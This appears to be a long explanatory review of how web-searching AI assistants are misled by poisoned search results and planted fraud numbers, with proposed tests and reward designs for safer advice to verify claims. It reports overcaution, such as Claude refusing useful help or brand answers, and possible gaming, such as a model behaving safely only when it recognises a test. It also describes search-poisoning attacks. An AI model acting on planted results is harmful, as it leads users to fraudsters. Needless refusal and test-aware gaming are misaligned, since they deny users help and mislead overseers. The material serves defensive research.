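Gemini 3 Flash was the hardest model to mislead in one test and the easiest in the other, probably in large part because the attacks differed. Chen and colleagues wrote whole pages to promote a product, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected signs that they were coordinated. Luo and Chen changed only one name on otherwise genuine pages, which left no such signs, and the models they tested couldn't search again. They also worked mainly in Chinese, although a smaller English version gave similar results for most models. A developer can't rely on a good score against one kind of attack to predict how a model will handle another.

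Chen and colleagues also show why a test should measure how often a model fails to give useful help. They asked for add-on "skills" for OpenClaw, a real AI agent, in ten situations where a mistake could have serious consequences. With clean search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave a useful answer, and in eight cases it rejected OpenClaw or its skills altogether. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well, but when the researchers planted an invented skill in the search results, it recommended that skill every time. Claude would score higher than GPT-5.4-mini on a test that used only poisoned results, but lower on one that used only clean results.

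### An invented company and a fake deal

Fractl's *Where AI recommendations actually come from* (2026) details the invented-company experiment that ConsumerAffairs described. Fractl, a marketing agency, gave each of nine models six search results, five for real competitors and one for a target company. The target was either a small real company, such as Attio, or an invented one, such as Vantreno. Fractl ran each model 672 times, varying the target's position in the results, how strongly its page praised it and the instructions to the model.

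When the instructions simply offered the search results, six models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 56% to 65%. Claude Fable 5 listed it in 31% of runs, and otherwise left it out and explained why. ConsumerAffairs therefore overstates this result when it reports that Fable 5 "consistently" identified the company as unverifiable.

All nine models recommended the real small companies in at least 85% of runs under the same conditions, so Fable 5 wasn't just rejecting unfamiliar names. But Fractl wrote the search results itself, and the experiment doesn't show how often a live search would return a page about a nonexistent company. Fractl also sells tools for companies that want to appear in AI answers.

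Nicole Franco of Fractl told ConsumerAffairs that she would also ask other models before a big purchase. Fractl's results suggest that most of them would recommend the same fake company if their searches returned the same page.

*AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test in which nine models did the buying. They made 6,156 Christmas shopping trips in total and bought the fake deal on 37% of them. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought it. If every model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

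A purchase is closer to real harm than a recommendation is. However, the test involved no people, so it doesn't show whether a shopper would have followed the same advice, or how often shoppers would come across such a deal. The deal was also obviously fake, so Claude Opus might still be deceived by a convincing one.

### Telling a model to be careful

The easiest defence is to add a line to the model's instructions telling it to be wary of unreliable pages, but this made little difference in *SafeSearch*. Having GPT-4.1-mini remove suspicious pages in a separate step before the assistant answered halved the failures, although it caught only 44% of the bad pages.

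GPT-4.1-mini could therefore recognise some bad pages when that was its only task, but it still relied on bad pages when answering questions, even with the reminder. It may not have checked whether pages were credible while answering. GPT-5-mini's reasoning summaries fit this explanation. It failed in 15% of the trials in which it discussed its sources' credibility and 35% of those in which it didn't, though this is only a correlation.

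*SafeSearch* also reports that GPT-5-mini failed in 151 of the 178 trials in which it didn't reflect on the search results, but the paper's other counts for the same trials imply 27 failures. The two numbers were probably swapped. If so, reflecting on the results made little difference.

Other tests found anything from a large benefit to serious harm.

| Test | What the instruction asked for | Effect on failures |
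| --- | --- | --- |
| Luo and Chen | Caution about unfamiliar brands, and more weight on agreement between sources | Rose by 10.5 percentage points on average |
| Chen and colleagues | Scrutiny of sources, cross-checking and a watch for planted instructions | Fell by 7 to 11 points in the three models tested |
| Fractl | Recommendations only of companies the model is confident exist | Fell to 0–4% in eight of nine models |

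Gemini 3.1 Pro had the worst result. Its failure rate rose by 44 points when it was given Luo and Chen's instruction. They suggest that the instruction makes a model focus on a planted name it would otherwise have ignored. The request to look for agreement may also have increased failures, because the researchers had altered three pages.

Fractl's instruction may have worked best because it gave the model a specific question to answer, which was whether the company exists. But it also led some models to stop recommending small real companies. It wouldn't help when a fraudster's phone number is given for a real bank, because the bank exists.

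### A proposed test of advice to verify

None of these tests measures the harm caused by advice to verify, and nobody appears to have published a study that does. Seer Interactive's *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time* suggests how common the advice is, though it didn't examine what happened to people who followed it. Claude gave no answer in 46% of 5,496 responses about brands, and would recommend visiting the brand's website instead.

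In each case of the proposed test, the assistant would answer the same question twice, once with each of two frozen copies of the same search results. Each case would also include a claim that the testers know to be true or false. In the clean copy, the obvious way of checking the claim works. The poisoned copy is identical except that, for example, one directory page lists a fake number for a building society's fraud line.

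The tester then has to follow the advice, because the two answers may be identical. "Search for the society's fraud number" looks equally reasonable whether or not the results are poisoned. A program could run the suggested search, open the top results and record which phone numbers a user would find. If the assistant says "call the number on your card", the user reaches the society in both versions.

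The test cases should include false claims that need checking, true claims that don't, and many small but genuine organisations. Otherwise, an assistant could score well by distrusting everything unfamiliar.

The test would report harm and lost help separately. Harm is the share of poisoned cases in which following the advice leads to a fraudulent page or number without a clear warning. Lost help is the share of clean cases in which the user is left with a mistake that a check would have corrected, or rejects something genuine. With invented results, three assistants might compare like this:

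| What the assistant does | Harm | Lost help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never suggests a check | 0% | 60% |
| Says "search for the number" | 30% | 10% |
| Says "call the number on your card" | 1% | 12% |

Adding the two scores would count a wasted phone call the same as an emptied account. A developer who wants a single number should first estimate how harmful each kind of failure is.

Matched pairs also make the test more precise. Suppose that in 500 pairs, the user ends up with the right answer in both copies 320 times, only in the clean copy 60 times, only in the poisoned copy 10 times, and in neither 110 times. Poisoning lowers the success rate by (60 − 10) / 500, or 10 percentage points. The standard error is √(60 + 10 − 50²/500) / 500, or about 1.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 13 points. With two unrelated sets of 500 questions and the same success rates,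 the interval would be about 4 to 16 points. Unrelated sets would need about three times as many questions to match the precision of the pairs.

### Following people to the outcome

A program follows advice literally, but people may not check at all, or may search in their own way instead of the way suggested, as many did in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. The proposal therefore includes a trial with volunteers.

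Each volunteer would get a small sum of real money to look after, a practice bank card and a suspicious message about the account. The researchers would randomly assign each volunteer an answer with no advice to check, advice to "verify with your bank", or advice to call the number on the card. Half of each group would search the clean copy of the web and half the poisoned copy. The researchers would record whether people checked, which page or number they reached, what details they gave away and whether they kept the money.

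The researchers would have to run every fake site and phone line themselves, use made-up passwords and card details, and explain the deception afterwards. They should also tell volunteers that the study is about online banking, because people who know it is about scams will probably be more careful than usual.

Suppose that, in the poisoned half of the trial, 6% of people told to "verify with your bank" gave away a password, compared with 3% of those given the card advice. The trial would need about 750 people per wording in that half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, it would need about 4,700 per wording. Because lower rates require more people, the trial should poison the results for half the volunteers instead of waiting for fraud to turn up naturally. The researchers can adjust for everyday conditions afterwards. For example, if 20% of people who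 meet a poisoned route give away their details, and 1.7% of routes are poisoned, about 0.34% of all users would come to harm.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

An assistant that gives no harmful links in 300 independent trials may still do so almost 1% of the time. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result still allows, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

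(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The last column below applies that rate to the roughly 15 million scam checks a month that OpenAI reports for ChatGPT.

| Trials with no failures | Highest rate still allowed | Failures per month at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.0% | 440,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 150,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 45,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,500 |

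A tester who has seen one failure needs about 4,700 trials to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, compared with 3,000 with no failures. The limit also depends on the statistical convention. Luo and Chen found no failures in 275 runs with unaltered pages and give an upper limit of 1.38%, while the formula above gives 1.1%, because they used a more cautious two-sided interval.

The trials also have to be independent, so asking 100 questions three times each isn't the same as asking 300 different questions. In Chen and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no failures in 264 attacks. If the attacks were independent, that would put its failure rate on such attacks below 1.1%. But the test used only 44 questions, with six attacks on each. If the model always responded the same way to all six attacks on a question, the test would amount to 44 trials, and the upper limit on its failure rate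 would be 6.6%.

The results of even 3,000 independent trials apply only to the kind of question in the sample. A test about large banks provides little evidence about how the assistant handles questions about small lenders, and fraudsters can focus on whatever the test left out.

### Why results age

Fraudsters can change what an assistant finds without changing the assistant. Luo and Chen describe a Chinese television investigation in March 2026 that exposed companies that could get a fake brand into assistants' top recommendations within hours. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Within a week, four tools were citing it. The researchers' posts on other topics mostly didn't have this effect, so a tester can't assume that every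 planted page will work.

A result can also become outdated overnight if a criminal registers a made-up domain that the test counted as a dead link.

After a study is published, a company may remove the fraudulent pages the study names or train its next model on the published questions. Repeating the study would then show improvement on those questions, even if the assistant's advice on new ones were as risky as before.

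Frozen search results avoid some of these problems because every model sees the same pages, but they gradually stop resembling what users find. Luo and Chen's pages date from April 2026. *SafeSearch* writes a new bad page for each test date, and it also reused one written on September 9, 2025. That page was nearly as effective eight days later among newer search results, though eight days is too short to show how quickly a test goes out of date.

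The models change too. The *SafeSearch* results are for models from 2025, and neither of the June 2026 tests includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models may do better, as Fable 5 did in Fractl's experiment, but the conflicting rankings make that hard to predict. A developer could keep one frozen set to compare versions of a model and also run new, unpublished questions on the live web each month.

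## How the behaviour can be trained

A developer whose assistant sends people to unsafe places can retrain the model. Training makes a model more likely to produce the answers the developer rewards, so the developer first has to decide what a good answer is.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI asks them to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does. It also asks them to take more care when they are less sure or when a mistake would do the user more harm. These two factors correspond to p and L in the rule for advising a check.

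OpenAI also ranks the possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a right answer with a hedge, no answer, a wrong answer with a hedge, and a confident wrong answer. This ranking doesn't distinguish safe ways of checking from dangerous ones. "I can't tell, so call the number on your card" and "I can't tell, so search for the number" both count as giving no answer, but the search is far more likely to lead to a fraudster.

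In OpenAI's examples of advice to check, the checks are harmless. In one, the model recommends a standard command on Macs and Linux computers for a calculation it can't do reliably. In another, it has written a poem with a fixed number of syllables per line and says the user may want to double-check. Other parts of the document are more relevant. OpenAI wants models to mention side effects of their advice that the user might not expect, which could include the risk that a search turns up scammers. It also gives text from web pages no authority, so a model should ignore instructions planted there, but this doesn't cover a fake phone number, which is a false fact rather than an instruction.

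OpenAI has since revised the document. An August update clarified how to handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). In October, the company reorganised the guidance around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists among them honesty about the model's uncertainty and attention to the foreseeable consequences of its actions. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

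In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the spec and found them similar in practice. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Telling a user to verify a claim is a hard case because the same advice can protect one user and endanger another.

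Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic says it wants Claude to understand the reasons for good behaviour instead of mechanically following rules. Its announcement discusses honesty and avoiding harm but not links or sources. Anthropic can also give Claude more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice. A short guideline on advice to verify could tell Claude to name a route that a fraudster is unlikely to control. Without one, Claude would have to work out from general principles that searching for a phone number is riskier than using the one on a bank card.

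### Example answers and preference comparisons

The most direct way to teach a model this rule is to show it good answers. People or another model write answers to thousands of questions like the bank customer's, and the developer trains the model to produce similar answers.

Preference comparisons go a step further. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a grader picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a scoring model, then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly. In a common version, if the scoring model gives answers A and B the scores a and b, the predicted chance that a grader prefers A is

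1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.

Anthropic uses Claude for much of this work. Claude writes conversations in which the constitution might matter, writes responses that fit it, and ranks possible responses. Anthropic can use all of this data to train later models. In the announcement, Anthropic gives no figures for how much this training changes Claude's behaviour and warns that Claude's answers may not always match the constitution.

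Graders who read only the answers could easily reward the riskier way of checking a claim. "Search for the society's fraud number" sounds helpful and applies to everyone, while "call the number on your card" is no use to someone without a card. If 60% of graders preferred the search, the scoring model would learn to score it about 0.4 points higher, and training would make that advice more common. The developer could reduce this problem by showing graders where each suggestion led.

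### Rewarding accurate confidence

In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A simple reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong guess then scores no worse than not answering, so the model learns to guess. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and colleagues at MIT, says that such rewards often make a model's confidence less accurate and increase the rate of wrong answers.

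In their method, the model also states its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The part in brackets, squared, is the *Brier score*, a standard penalty for inaccurate confidence.

The table shows the rewards for a model that gives a building society's fraud number and has a 60% chance of being right.

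| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero when q equals p, and the first grows as the answer becomes more likely to be right. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting its true confidence. Damani and colleagues prove this in general.

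*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns against a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, because a model could avoid it by giving wrong answers with almost no confidence. In the same example, an honest model would earn an average of −0.07 with a logarithmic penalty, less than the 0 earned by a model that deliberately gave a wrong number and stated 0% confidence. With the Brier score, the honest model would earn 0.36 and the other model would still earn 0.

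*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by considering users with different risk tolerances. If every level of risk tolerance is equally common, the average reward across users is 2qc − q², which equals Damani's reward because c is always 0 or 1.

That assumption isn't a good fit for advice to verify. With the invented bank figures from earlier, an open search is worth advising only if the claim has at least a 3.25% chance of being wrong, so it is worth advising at 95% confidence but not at 99%. Yet a model that is right 95% of the time loses only 0.0016 points on average by reporting 99% confidence. The method allows other distributions of risk, so a developer could give more weight to cautious users.

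*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward, using the confidence a model states while reasoning as well as the confidence it attaches to its final answer.

All these methods need questions with known answers, and they train a numerical confidence level rather than the wording a user sees. In its October 2025 guidance, OpenAI tells models to avoid percentages by default and use phrases such as "I think", so a developer would still have to teach the model which phrase goes with which number. Accurate confidence also doesn't make the suggested way of checking a claim safe. A model could correctly say that it is 60% sure and then send the user to a planted phone number.

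### Rewarding supported citations

Developers can also reward a model for citing pages that support what it says. *DR Tulu* (2025) does this while training a model to write long research reports. A program divides the answer into claims and finds the sources cited for each one. It then calculates the share of citations that point to sources in a store of collected text, so a made-up citation lowers the score. A language model judges whether the sources fully support each claim (1 point), partly support it (0.5) or don't support it (0). A claim with no citation gets 1 point if the judge decides it didn't need one.

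*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains similar research agents, gives a weight of 0.6 to the quality of the support and 0.4 to the format of the citations. If these weights are combined with *DR Tulu*'s definitions, an answer in the bank case that cites a fraudster's page for the society's phone number scores 1.0, because the citation is in the store and the page fully supports the claim. "Call the number on your card" scores at most 0.6, because *DR Tulu* gives a format score of 0 to any answer without citations, even though this advice needs none. The citation reward would therefore favour the planted number, but it is only part of the full reward in both projects, and neither project was designed to detect fraud.

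Another approach limits what the model can cite. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to find the paper that a passage should cite. The model's final choice must be a paper that it has retrieved and that appears in Semantic Scholar, an index of academic work. It makes eight attempts at each passage and can take up to five actions per attempt, such as searching or reading a paper. The reward depends only on whether it chooses the right paper, so it can develop its own way of searching.

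This rule makes it impossible to cite a paper that doesn't exist, however badly the training goes. The web has no equivalent index of honest pages. A financial regulator's register comes closest, but it covers only one kind of organisation.

A developer could reward the use of a checking tool in the same way, by giving points only when the model runs the tool and acts on the result. The second condition matters because a model can run a tool and ignore the result, as GPT-5 nano did with urlhealth.

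### A combined reward for advice to verify

Nobody appears to have published a method for training an assistant to give safe advice to verify, so the following is a proposal. It adds four scores:

R = accuracy + check + route − length

The accuracy score is the reward from Damani and colleagues. The check score is 1 if the answer suggests a check where one is worthwhile, −1 if it suggests one where it isn't, and 0 otherwise. This score resembles *DR Tulu*'s judgement of whether a claim needed a citation. The developer should use the stakes and how often the model is wrong on such questions to decide which cases need a check, because a case can still need one when the model guesses correctly.

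A program scores the route by following the advice in a frozen copy of the web, as in the test proposed earlier. A genuine page or number scores 1, a route that doesn't exist scores −1 and a fraudulent one scores −3. An answer that suggests no check scores 0. The program also deducts 0.002 points for each word.

In this invented example, the bank message is fake but the model thinks it is probably genuine.

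| Answer | Accuracy | Check | Route | Length | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain it is genuine; no check | −1.00 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 | −1.02 |
| 60% sure; search for the number (finds a fake) | −0.36 | 1 | −3 | −0.04 | −2.40 |
| 60% sure; call the number on the card | −0.36 | 1 | 1 | −0.04 | 1.60 |
| The same, with 130 words of general warnings | −0.36 | 1 | 1 | −0.30 | 1.34 |

The share of poisoned cases in the training also affects what the model learns. Leaving aside accuracy and length, if a share s of searches lead to a fake number, advice to search scores an average of 2 − 4s, the card advice scores 2 and saying nothing scores 0. If half the searches were poisoned, advice to search would score no better than saying nothing. At 1.7%, the rate at which Netcraft found malicious links in answers, it would score 1.93. The card advice would still be best, but for a customer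 without a card, advice to search would be much better than saying nothing. The developer can therefore include many poisoned cases but should weight them less, to match how often people meet such pages.

Earlier papers have combined scores in this way. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) trains search agents on a weighted sum of accuracy and faithfulness to the evidence. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) finds that rewarding only the final answer misses shortcuts and hallucinations, so it adds a score for well-supported reasoning, but only when the final answer is right. This condition would be a mistake for advice to verify, because a check is most valuable when the answer is wrong, and the model would then get no credit for suggesting a safe check. It would make more sense to withhold the check score whenever the suggested check leads the user to a fraudster.

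### How the training can go wrong

A model trained this way may learn to add a warning to every answer, especially if graders penalise missing warnings but not needless ones. The −1 for an unnecessary check is meant to prevent this. Rewarding accurate confidence should also help, because a model that is right 95% of the time loses about 0.12 points on average if its stated confidence is 60%. However, the proof by Damani and colleagues covers stated confidence, so extending it to warnings is an inference.

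The opposite failure is a model that never gives links, which is the safest choice if bad links lose points and good ones earn none. *DR Tulu* counters this by deducting points when a claim needs a citation and lacks one. A developer could copy that penalty without copying its zero score for answers with no citations, since the best advice to verify a claim often needs no link.

A grader that relies on a site's reputation could teach the model to cite only famous sites. The training cases should therefore include many small organisations whose real domains the developer has confirmed, and the grader should reward the right domain rather than the best-known one. *ATTRICITE* similarly rewards a specific choice, since a model that always picked a famous paper would usually fail. But it accepts only the paper the original author cited, even if another would support the passage equally well. A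 web version should accept any genuine source, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid good pages the developer hadn't listed.

The model could also learn to suggest routes that look safe to a grader but don't exist. It might tell a customer whose savings account has no card to "call the number on your card", or tell a customer of a company that offers support only by chat to "use the company's official helpline". A grader who judges only the wording would reward both. The program can detect the missing helpline by following the route, and each training case should state what the user has so that the program can also detect the missing card. *ATTRICITE* requires the model to retrieve a source before citing it. This rule prevents made-up sources more reliably than a penalty would, but it doesn't apply to a route the model describes in words.

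The hardest failure to detect is a model giving safe advice only when it recognises a test. It could learn to recognise tests by the old dates on frozen web pages or the lack of any history for an invented company such as PharmaX. Under OpenAI's new guidance, as Mowshowitz quotes it, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like an evaluation. Mowshowitz asks why the guidance mentions only side effects, and the guidance alone isn't evidence that a model will comply.

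A developer can look for this problem by giving the model the same case twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without, and comparing the advice. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's existing tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. When testing advice to verify claims, a developer should keep some cases out of training and run others on the live web. None of the studies above shows that any of these steps would prevent the failure.

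### Training compared with changing the system

A model's knowledge is fixed after training, but fraudsters keep registering domains. In Unit 42's postal case, a penalty for dead links would have discouraged the made-up address only until the attacker registered it. After that, the address would have counted as a success. The reward should therefore depend on who owns the domain rather than whether the page loads.

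The table shows how several measures would deal with a domain that a criminal registers after training ends.

| Measure | What it can do | What it can't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train the model to avoid known bad domains | Avoid the ones on the list | Recognise the new domain |
| Train the model to suggest routes the user already has | Keep the user away from the domain altogether | Help users who have no such route |
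| Let the assistant link only to pages it has retrieved | Stop it from writing the domain from memory | Stop a search from returning the domain later |
| Check each link when the assistant answers | Notice that the domain is only days old | Tell a new scam from a new charity by age alone |

Developers can also change the surrounding system much faster than they can retrain the model. If a bank reports a fake site, developers can block it the same day. A rule in the software applies to every answer, whereas a trained habit only makes safe advice more likely.

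A link filter can check only the links in an answer. If the assistant says "search for the society's fraud number", the user searches elsewhere and the filter can't check the results. A developer can protect people who prefer to search for themselves, as those in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues did, mainly through the wording of the advice. Training or a standing instruction to the model can improve that wording, but telling models to be careful has had mixed results, which suggests that a developer should test any such instruction before relying on it.
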